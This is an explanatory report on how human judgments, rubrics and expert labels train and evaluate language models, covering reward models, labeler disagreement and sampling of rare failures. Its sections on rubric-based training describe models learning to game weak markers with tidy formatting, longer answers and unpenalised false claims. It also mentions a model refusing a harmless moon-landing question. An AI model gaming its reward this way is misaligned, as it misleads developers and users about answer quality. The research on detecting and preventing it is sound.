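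Labelers judged the resulting model to be less harmful than one trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain its objections instead of just refusing. The researchers wrote the principles themselves, though Anthropic later consulted the public on another set.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) are closer to a rubric. Researchers wrote statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "it apologizes" or "it judges the user." They also wrote rules for which statements should be true of an ideal answer in each kind of situation. For example, a refusal should include a short apology but no lecture. A model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a simple formula turned the estimates into a reward. The researchers added this reward to the score from a reward model for helpfulness.

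The researchers measured how often the trained model avoided unsafe answers and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. The F1 score combining the two was 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. Written rules also make the policy easier to change. If OpenAI decided that refusals shouldn't apologize, researchers could edit a rule instead of collecting new labels.

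### Mistakes that training finds

A marker can misread an answer, and a model in training can learn to exploit such mistakes, as it can with a step-level reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a model with either a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checking both markers against a panel of three leading models.

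Before training began, the GPT-4o-mini marker wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and the stronger marker did so on about 5% of each. The researchers then looked at criteria for which the model being trained had just started to receive credit. In medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits early on and 65% by the end, but the share for the stronger marker stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the stronger marker kept improving on HealthBench, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked and then got worse.

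The panel could be wrong too, but its members matched human graders fairly well, with macro F1 scores of about 0.8. *RubricHub* (2026) also found good agreement between people and larger models on 940 criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.80.

Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors by listing each requirement as a separate criterion. In 36% of the wrong credits, the criterion combined several requirements and the answer met only some of them. If the pharmacist had written "gives the limit as eight tablets and warns against alcohol" as one criterion, the marker might have given Answer B full credit for the number alone. Another 35% of the wrong credits were for content the answer only implied, and the rest were for related but different content.

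A marker may misapply even good criteria. In *RubricBench*, judges using human rubrics reached only about 85% accuracy. They sometimes noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained things better.

### Learning the wording

Many rubrics include criteria such as "well organized". A model can satisfy these criteria in every rubric by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

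Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in *Rubric Dropout* by training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the marker. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench's hardest prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. The scores from both markers rose at first. Claude's then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

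Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Late in training, this raised Claude's average score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine.

But the scores still fell from their peaks. On science, the ordinary model had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than ignoring criteria. A developer could use an expensive marker only occasionally, to check when to stop.

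Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to do this without another marker. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

### What nobody thought to write

Suppose a model answers the painkiller question with "Sorry about your headache. You can take eight tablets a day, all at once if you like, but avoid alcohol." This answer scores 100% because it meets the three positive criteria and avoids the negative one. The pharmacist didn't think to rule out taking a whole day's tablets together. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a model-written rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does this but adds a false statement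 gets full marks.

A better marker can't fix this, because the marker is already applying the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical prompts with the stronger marker. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.1 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

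The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight was on things to include and only 9% on things to avoid or get right. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

This result is worrying, but it may not apply fully to expert rubrics, because a model wrote the rubrics used in training. In HealthBench, physicians put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid or get right. No people took part in the comparison, so the panel may have been too hard on long answers that patients would have found useful.

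More negative criteria might help if they describe faults that models have. The negative criteria that a model wrote for Gunjal and colleagues made no difference to the final score, perhaps because the model couldn't predict which mistakes were likely. *Rubricon* has a model write deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, asks another model to find those faults, and adds criteria against them. This step raised the average correlation with the experts' rankings from 0.36 to 0.39, the largest improvement from any step in the method's first round.

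Developers can also keep adding criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts from human-written rubrics, with about 10 criteria for a general prompt and 18 for an expert one. It then draws new criteria from comparisons between answers. The pharmacist could do something similar by occasionally reading a few of the highest-scoring answers. She would notice the advice to take eight tablets at once and could add a fifth line to the rubric.

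## Can experts reliably label harms that are hard to see?

A rubric covers only the harms its author thought of, and a preference comparison captures only those the labeler notices. Some harmful replies seem kind, sensible and correct. A man who believes his neighbors are spying on him may feel better after reading that this sounds frightening and getting suggestions on where to look for cameras, but the reply strengthens his belief. A woman who plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant may enjoy reading that the plan is bold and well thought out, but the praise could lead her to overlook the risk. A reply may correctly give a medicine's usual limit as eight tablets a day, which may be too high for someone with liver disease. A lonely user may gradually come to rely on a model that is always available and gives patient replies, and stop calling his friends, although no single reply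 did him any obvious harm.

### Why an ordinary labeler may prefer the harmful reply

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. Both groups rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated or dismissed the person's emotions.

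The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the cases that the experts considered dismissive. One of these replies included "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, only one thought it was dismissive, while one thought it validated her emotions, one thought it encouraged her to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way.

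Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions, or simply put in less effort. The median agreement between two experts was 0.58, using a version of kappa that treats a near miss as partial agreement. Between crowdworkers and the experts' median rating, it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports the higher figure.)

The researchers conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closes the gap, but their evidence on training is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In one dataset, crowdworkers with an hour's training agreed with the experts at 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37 on the three questions, while the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.53, 0.76 and 0.29. The crowdworkers therefore agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other on two of the three questions, although matching the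 median of three experts is easier than matching one expert.

Ordinary labelers may even judge how a reply feels better than experts do. On six questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. Their ratings agreed more closely with the crowdworkers' (median agreement of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). But the man who fears his neighbors also feels supported, even though the reply harms him. A developer who wants to prevent that kind of harm can't rely on ratings of how supportive a reply feels, even when they come from the users themselves. Users' ratings can also teach a model to flatter.

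### What the labeler can't see

Expertise doesn't help a rater who lacks the relevant facts about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much such facts change safety ratings of health and financial advice from three leading models. OpenAI's o3 rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote the personal profiles. For the most vulnerable people, the average rating of the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

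The researchers then added as many as five facts about the person to the question so that the model could adapt its advice. This did not close the gap, whether they used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention or the facts that professionals considered most relevant.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found the same problem in real use. The study collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies first without background information, then with a profile based on the user's earlier conversations. Without the profile, it rated between 21% and 26% of conversations in each country as high-risk. With the profile, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated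 high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fasting or lifting weights is fine for most adults, but not for someone with an eating disorder or a recent operation.

The size of the effect is uncertain because no clinician rated the replies in either study, and a model may be more likely to flag danger when it has just read about an illness. But no pharmacist could tell that eight tablets is too many if the user mentioned her liver disease in a different conversation last month. The pharmacist would need the user's history, which takes time to read and which the user may not want to share.

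### Harm that builds up over a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied harm over longer exchanges. In its system, SIM-VAIL, one model plays a user with a psychological vulnerability, such as psychosis or fear of abandonment, and an aim, such as getting a belief confirmed. The simulated user talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. Another model then scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on each of 13 kinds of risk.

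In 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users, the chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversation went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Risk was highest when ordinarily supportive behavior reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, reassurance might help someone nervous about an exam but worsen a compulsion to seek reassurance. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so these results don't show how often real users encounter them.

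The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged 0.41 points lower on a 10-point scale than in the original conversation, a small but lasting improvement. It may be worth paying a labeler to find where a conversation starts to go wrong, as with the first mistake in a chain of reasoning.

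Subtle harms are harder to label than a faulty line of arithmetic. OpenAI says that recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs may be subtle and spread across otherwise ordinary messages. Even in the SIM-VAIL study, the doctors who checked the model's scores saw only one message and one reply at a time. One of the lead researchers, a psychiatrist, rated 270 whole conversations, and his ratings matched the model's fairly well. But he had helped design the system, so we can't conclude from his ratings that independent experts would agree about harm that builds up slowly.

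### Three psychiatrists, three standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of expert agreement on single replies. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and four models produced 360 replies. Three psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

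The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(replies) is the variance due to some replies being better than others, and V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter overall. V(rest) covers everything else, including carelessness and disagreements about particular replies. An ICC of 1 means all raters agree on the score for each reply. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

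| Factor | ICC of one psychiatrist's rating | ICC of the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Being clear about the limits of an AI | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Interviews after the rating help explain the low figures. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was the most lenient, with an average rating of 4.19. Psychiatrist B, at 3.76, worried that a cold but safe reply would make the user close the chat and not seek help. Psychiatrist C, at 3.64, emphasized that a reply might suit one culture and be wrong for another.

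The experts differed most when rating how replies handled the limits of an AI. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional, so C gave 92% of the replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied with replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. On this factor, C's average was 2.1 and A's was 3.8.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Their ratings differed from their joint average by about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. This gap is statistically significant but small.

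The low ICCs are worrying, but they make the problem look worse than it is for some uses. The study used ICC(2,1), which treats a consistent difference in strictness as unreliability. Such a difference doesn't affect preference comparisons. If C marks every reply two points lower than A, both still choose the same one. For ratings on the limits of an AI, the ICC was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended weakly to favor the same replies once strictness is set aside. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20 for the same ratings. Jafari and colleagues say that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a large gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative.

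The ICC also depends on how much the replies differ. If most are reasonably good, V(replies) is small, and disagreements of half a point can outweigh it. The same psychiatrists would probably have had a higher ICC on a set that included many terrible replies, but that wouldn't help a developer much, because the hard part is choosing between replies that all look reasonable.

With only three raters, we can't tell whether a psychiatrist's scores reflect a clinical outlook or a personal habit of marking high or low. We also can't tell how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same reply twice. The paper describes its harm scales in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether C's high scores on them meant the most harm or the least. But A and C each had a clear, defensible rule about the limits of an AI, so the disagreement on that factor, at least, wasn't just noise.

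### How 77% agreement can mean very little

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

How good this agreement is depends on how many replies were undesirable. If half were, two clinicians choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and agreement of 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, and each clinician rejected a fifth of the replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and the kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. Kappa and ICC are nearly the same for yes-or-no judgments, so this second range is about as low as the psychiatrists' range in the table.

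OpenAI's post doesn't include the share of replies that were undesirable. That share may have been well above a fifth, because the company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI describes the clinicians' reliability as "fair".

An even higher agreement rate can be uninformative. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* that three clinicians agreed 96% of the time on whether revised replies were adequate. But only about 1% of one clinician's scores were still inadequate after the revision, and three people who each rejected a random 1% of replies would all agree 97% of the time. The researchers also report 100% "majority agreement", which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

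### What it costs to average the disagreement away

Developers often handle noisy ratings by averaging several, and the SIM-VAIL study gives an idea of what each rating costs. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, mostly in the United Kingdom, for a total of 31 sessions, which typically lasted 22 minutes and paid $65 each. The doctors produced 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, at about $4.13 a rating in labeler pay alone. Each doctor also judged whether the user's message was realistic, so that figure covers slightly more than a safety rating.

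The ICC of a single doctor's rating was 0.31, even though the researchers had chosen exchanges from every level of the model's scale, from safe to clearly harmful, which should have made agreement easier. But the doctors weren't necessarily specialists. Of the ten who named their field, most were general practitioners, one was an anesthesiologist, and none was a psychiatrist.

The doctors' ratings were also the main human check on SIM-VAIL's automatic scores. After the researchers adjusted for strictness, the correlation was 0.41 between two doctors and 0.49 between a doctor and the model. The higher figure doesn't mean the model understood the risks better, because each doctor's ratings are noisy and a steadier rater can agree with each doctor more than the doctors agree with each other. In a separate test on easier, extreme cases, the model almost perfectly distinguished replies written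 to be very risky from those written to be safe.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rating:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of raters. If ρ is 0.30, then 30% of the variance comes from real differences between replies and 70% from noise. Averaging seven independent ratings doesn't change the 30%, but it divides the noise by seven, to 10% of the original variance. The reliability of the average is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75.

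| Reliability of one rating | Example | Raters needed for 0.75 | Cost per reply at $4.13 a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Experts on empathy (median question) | 3 | $12 |
| 0.30 | Psychiatrists on active listening | 7 | $29 |
| 0.09 | Psychiatrists on the limits of an AI | 31 | $128 |

The formula applies to ICC(2,1), and it reproduces the reliabilities that Jafari and colleagues report for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings. For example, averaging three ratings that each have a reliability of 0.087 gives a reliability of about 0.22. The cost estimates are rougher, since a psychiatrist may charge more than a general practitioner, and a whole conversation takes longer to read than one exchange.

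A developer may not need to pay this much for training data. A reward model learns from thousands of replies, and random errors in their labels partly cancel out. Seven thousand replies with one rating each may therefore train it better than a thousand replies with seven ratings each. Averaging several ratings per reply is more useful for a test set, where each label is treated as the correct answer.

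### When the average is wrong

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one true score. But suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's view of what an AI must disclose and half share C's. A supportive reply that recommends a therapist but doesn't mention being an AI gets a 4 from the first group and a 2 from the second. With enough raters, the average will reliably be about 3, even though none of them gave the reply a 3. If the developer recruits mostly psychiatrists like C, the average will be just as reliable, but near 2.

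Adding raters therefore gives a more precise measure of the mix of opinions on the panel, but it doesn't establish which opinion is right. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes the model will make and who will bear the risk.

Averaging experts' scores doesn't always produce a bad policy. A model trained to maximize the average may learn to satisfy every expert by being warm, recommending a therapist, and mentioning that it is an AI. Averaging fails when the experts' standards conflict. For example, one expert might want the model to give a suicidal user a crisis number and end the discussion, while another might think that ending it would leave the user more alone. A reply halfway between the two might satisfy neither expert and help the user less than either approach.

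### Narrower questions, discussion and keeping the disagreement

Asking for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score from 1 to 5 removes small disagreements, such as whether a good reply deserves a 4 or a 5, but not large ones. If the pass mark is 3, A would still pass many of the replies that C fails. The verdict also omits severity, so a slightly cold reply and one that encourages suicide may both count as "undesirable".

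Changing the question seems more useful, because experts in the empathy study agreed most when they could point to something in the text. Their median agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.69 on whether it encouraged the person to say more, but only 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. The pattern was similar in *MATRI* (2026), a project on a multilingual health assistant, where agreement among three maternal-health professionals was 0.45 on whether an answer was correct and 0.14 on how well it communicated.

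*RubricsTree* (2026) replaced overall scores for health advice with many yes-or-no criteria. Agreement between an automatic judge and a panel of six experts, measured by intraclass correlation, rose from 0.29 to 0.88. This result doesn't show how well the experts agreed with each other.

Narrow questions can also show what labelers disagree about. A and C would presumably agree on whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, but they disagree on how much this should count. A developer could ask labelers the factual question, perhaps without needing psychiatrists, and then set the weight openly, as with physicians' criteria in a rubric. But some harms don't correspond to anything a labeler can point to. Judging whether a friendly reply will make a lonely man more dependent on the model requires a prediction about him, and simpler wording won't make that prediction easier.

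Experts might come to apply more similar standards if they discussed them. Jafari and colleagues are skeptical, because their psychiatrists had already practiced together for 90 minutes. They worry that a longer discussion would produce conformity instead of better judgments. But they didn't test a longer one, and some evidence suggests that training helps. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained raters of supportive conversations reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. Communication researchers commonly train raters on a detailed scheme until they agree well enough.

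High agreement after such training shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that the scheme is right. To check for conformity, researchers could have two groups discuss the standards separately, then compare their labels. If each group agrees internally but not with the other, the discussion has only led each group to adopt its own convention.

The remaining option is to keep every rating and record who gave it and why. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start. A developer could then train a model to predict how each outlook would rate a reply, and choose the one that fits the product. A crisis line might use ratings from experts who put immediate safety first. A general chatbot is harder, because the developer doesn't know whether the next user is in danger or just curious about ways to relax. In that case, strong disagreement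 can at least serve as a warning, so that the model acts more cautiously or a person reviews the conversation. These are proposals, and the study didn't train a model to test them. (People also disagree along social and cultural lines, which calls for a wider range of labelers and not just more psychiatrists.)

### Does training on expert labels reduce these harms?

OpenAI's work is the largest attempt among these studies. Clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the replies of different models, and advised on written guides to good and bad behavior. OpenAI used the guides both to train GPT-5 and to test it. Clinicians then found that the new GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, with reductions of 39% for severe mental health symptoms, 42% for emotional reliance, and 52% for suicide and self-harm.

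GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so we can't credit the clinicians with all of that improvement. OpenAI also compared the update with the previous version of GPT-5, which is a fairer test. On difficult conversations, the share of replies that followed the guides rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for self-harm. But an automatic grader produced these scores. They show the model learned to follow OpenAI's guides, which probably made its replies safer. They don't separate the effect of expert labels from other changes, or measure whether users were better off.

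Rahman and colleagues used human ratings to train a small model that scores therapy-style replies on seven qualities, including safety and empathy. Other models then used its scores to revise replies. One clinician rated 267 replies before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and the average rose from 4.26 to 4.69 out of 5. Replies first rated 3 or lower gained 2.45 points on average, though some would have scored higher on a second rating anyway, because low scores are partly due to chance. When GPT-4o did the rating, removing the small model made the improvement 0.21 points smaller. The small model therefore seems to have helped, even though the model that wrote the replies never trained on the ratings.

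The safety result is harder to trust. The paper reports an initial average safety score of 4.95, but also reports that 10.1% of the replies scored 3 or lower. That would limit the average to about 4.80, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Chatbots that behave better in the conversations experts studied may not give better everyday advice. The SIM-VAIL study found that newer chatbots were generally less concerning than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. But in the donated ChatGPT conversations, the share of high-risk health advice rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This doesn't prove that the advice got worse, because people may have brought more serious problems to the newer models and a model did the rating. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the user's conversation history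 already contained the information needed to avoid most of the harms they found.

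## How many people and situations must the data cover?

Any set of human judgments may omit people who would have judged differently and situations in which the model fails. Psychiatrists, for example, judge by the standards of their profession, and they can judge only the replies they are shown.

Recruiting more people and covering more situations fix different gaps in the data. Having a hundred more labelers read the same painkiller question won't show how the model answers someone with liver disease. Ten thousand new questions would cover more situations, but if about 40 contractors judged all the answers, as they did for InstructGPT, the model would still learn the preferences of those 40.

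### Whose judgments are missing?

Several research teams have collected judgments from wider pools of people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people talked to language models about topics they chose, some of them controversial, and scored the answers on a slider. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), every labeler judged the safety of the same conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset for which labelers picked the best of four answers.

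| Dataset | People | Where they came from | Judgments per person | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries | About 46 scores | 1 |
| DICES (smaller set) | 123, of whom 104 did reliable work | United States | 350 conversations | 104 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 67 choices (median) | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Collecting data from a broad range of people can be cheap. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so pay for the whole dataset came to about £15,750. But they were all English-speaking crowdworkers and still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, and two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

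In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models depended on who scored them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among people from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among people from Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since the top ten models were barely distinguishable in random samples of 100 people. But people also disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

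Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew between 10 and 100 people at random from the US sample, took the model those people rated highest, and checked how the full sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. A hundred men chose worse for the population than a hundred representative people did. A hundred white people seemed to choose better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, a harm that the average wouldn't show. Even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice from a set of up to four.

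The DICES labelers disagreed about which conversations were safe. The majority's verdict differed from an in-house expert's on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert considered a conversation unsafe and the majority didn't. The experts may have recognized real dangers, or they may have just applied a policy that the public doesn't share, since they also write the company's labeling guidelines. Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, with Latino labelers agreeing most by one measure and white labelers by two others.

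Both studies show that judgments depend on who gives them. Neither trained a model on its data, so they don't show that a model trained on judgments from a broader pool of people serves people better.

### Answers that nobody could choose

Recruiting a wider range of labelers achieves little if the replies they choose from all reflect the same outlook. For example, if a user writes that she is struggling with a loss and all four replies are secular, a labeler who would like the reply to mention faith can't choose one that does.

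To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers to each, some of which the researchers had selected to express opposing values. The values lay on two scales from international surveys, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country were spread across both scales. The 21 models the researchers tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's scores.

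Some of the variation between people must be chance, because each person's position on a scale depends on about seven choices, and someone who clicked at random would often seem to lean one way. The evidence that the models' answers are narrow is stronger. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values.

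The researchers then tried to train Llama models toward each end of the two scales, using the prompts from PRISM. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers did barely better than chance against the originals, even when the answers came from 21 models. The win rate rose to about 70% to 90% when the training answers were deliberately varied. This experiment shows that a value is easier to learn when the answers differ on it. But because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show what a model would gain from the human choices in Community Alignment.

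### What does an average hide?

Suppose that, of two replies to the grieving user, 60% of labelers prefer the secular one and 40% prefer the religious one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the secular reply should score higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model would learn the same gap if every labeler were nearly indifferent and picked the secular reply six times out of ten. A developer who pools the votes without recording who cast them can't tell these cases apart, even though two users in five would get a reply they like less in the first case and nobody would mind much in the second.

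Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the starting odds of the secular reply over the religious one by

exp(gap / β)

If β is 0.1 and the two replies start out equally likely, the odds in favor of the majority's preferred reply become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A 60% majority would get that reply 98% of the time.

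To avoid this, a developer has to record who made each judgment, which creates privacy risks when the profiles include people's religion or politics. The developer also needs enough judgments from each group. The number of people needed to estimate what share of a group prefers an answer is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true share, e is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The worst case is an even split, with p at 0.5. For an error of five percentage points, n is then 385.

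A sample of 385 people covers one group and one question. Five countries would need 1,925 people, and the difference between any two countries would be uncertain by about 7 points. Collecting 385 judgments would take nearly 13 hours of labeling at two minutes per conversation, the typical time for DICES labelers. The margin is about 31 points for the Community Alignment prompts that ten people judged. The formula also assumes a random sample of the group, but 385 English-speaking crowdworkers in Brazil are not a random sample of Brazilians.

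Fortunately, many questions don't need this precision. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, and mostly agreed. When they rated the importance of a model sharing their values, the average was 54 and opinions varied widely. For a painkiller's daily limit, a developer needs a pharmacist and not a census. On contested subjects, a model may also learn patterns across prompts, so that a group's choices about grief help to predict its choices about marriage. (Disagreement among clinicians shows that even expert questions can be contested.)

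### Asking the public about the rules

People can also vote on general rules for a model instead of judging its answers one by one. As with a rubric, each judgment then applies to many answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

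Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that couldn't work as rules, which left 275.

An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. One with 95% and 50% would score only 0.475, even if the first group were large enough to give it a big overall majority. Statements received only about 139 votes each on average, so support for a typical statement was uncertain by around 8 points, and some statements near the cutoff were probably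 included or excluded by chance.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough for the algorithm to treat as a group. A small religious community whose members voted partly with each side could lose every vote that mattered to it.

The researchers rewrote the chosen statements as instructions for Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

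The two models had nearly the same scores in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public rules relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas of a standard test, including disability, age and religion. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The models differed slightly in harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to one model winning 53% of comparisons. It isn't clear which model did better, because the paper labels that score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

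These results suggest that public rules can change a model without making it less capable. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure how closely the model followed the rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two rules conflict, and people often disagree most about these conflicts.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that covered more countries but gave the public less direct control. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model that ranked the same answers by OpenAI's existing rules agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to its rules,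 then adopted some and rejected or postponed others after internal review. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it doesn't report whether the changes affected a trained model.

### Why ordinary samples miss rare failures

If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce 1,000 such replies a day. But a labeler who read 1,000 random conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

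If a failure has frequency p, the probability of seeing it at least once in n random conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure, the number of sampled conversations, n, has to be about 3/p, where p is the fraction of conversations in which the failure occurs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, n is about 30,000. At two minutes per conversation, labelers would spend 1,000 hours reading and find three examples on average. This assumes that they recognize the failure and that the sample resembles real use. If the prompts come from people who never mention an illness, even a million prompts won't include one that mentions liver disease.

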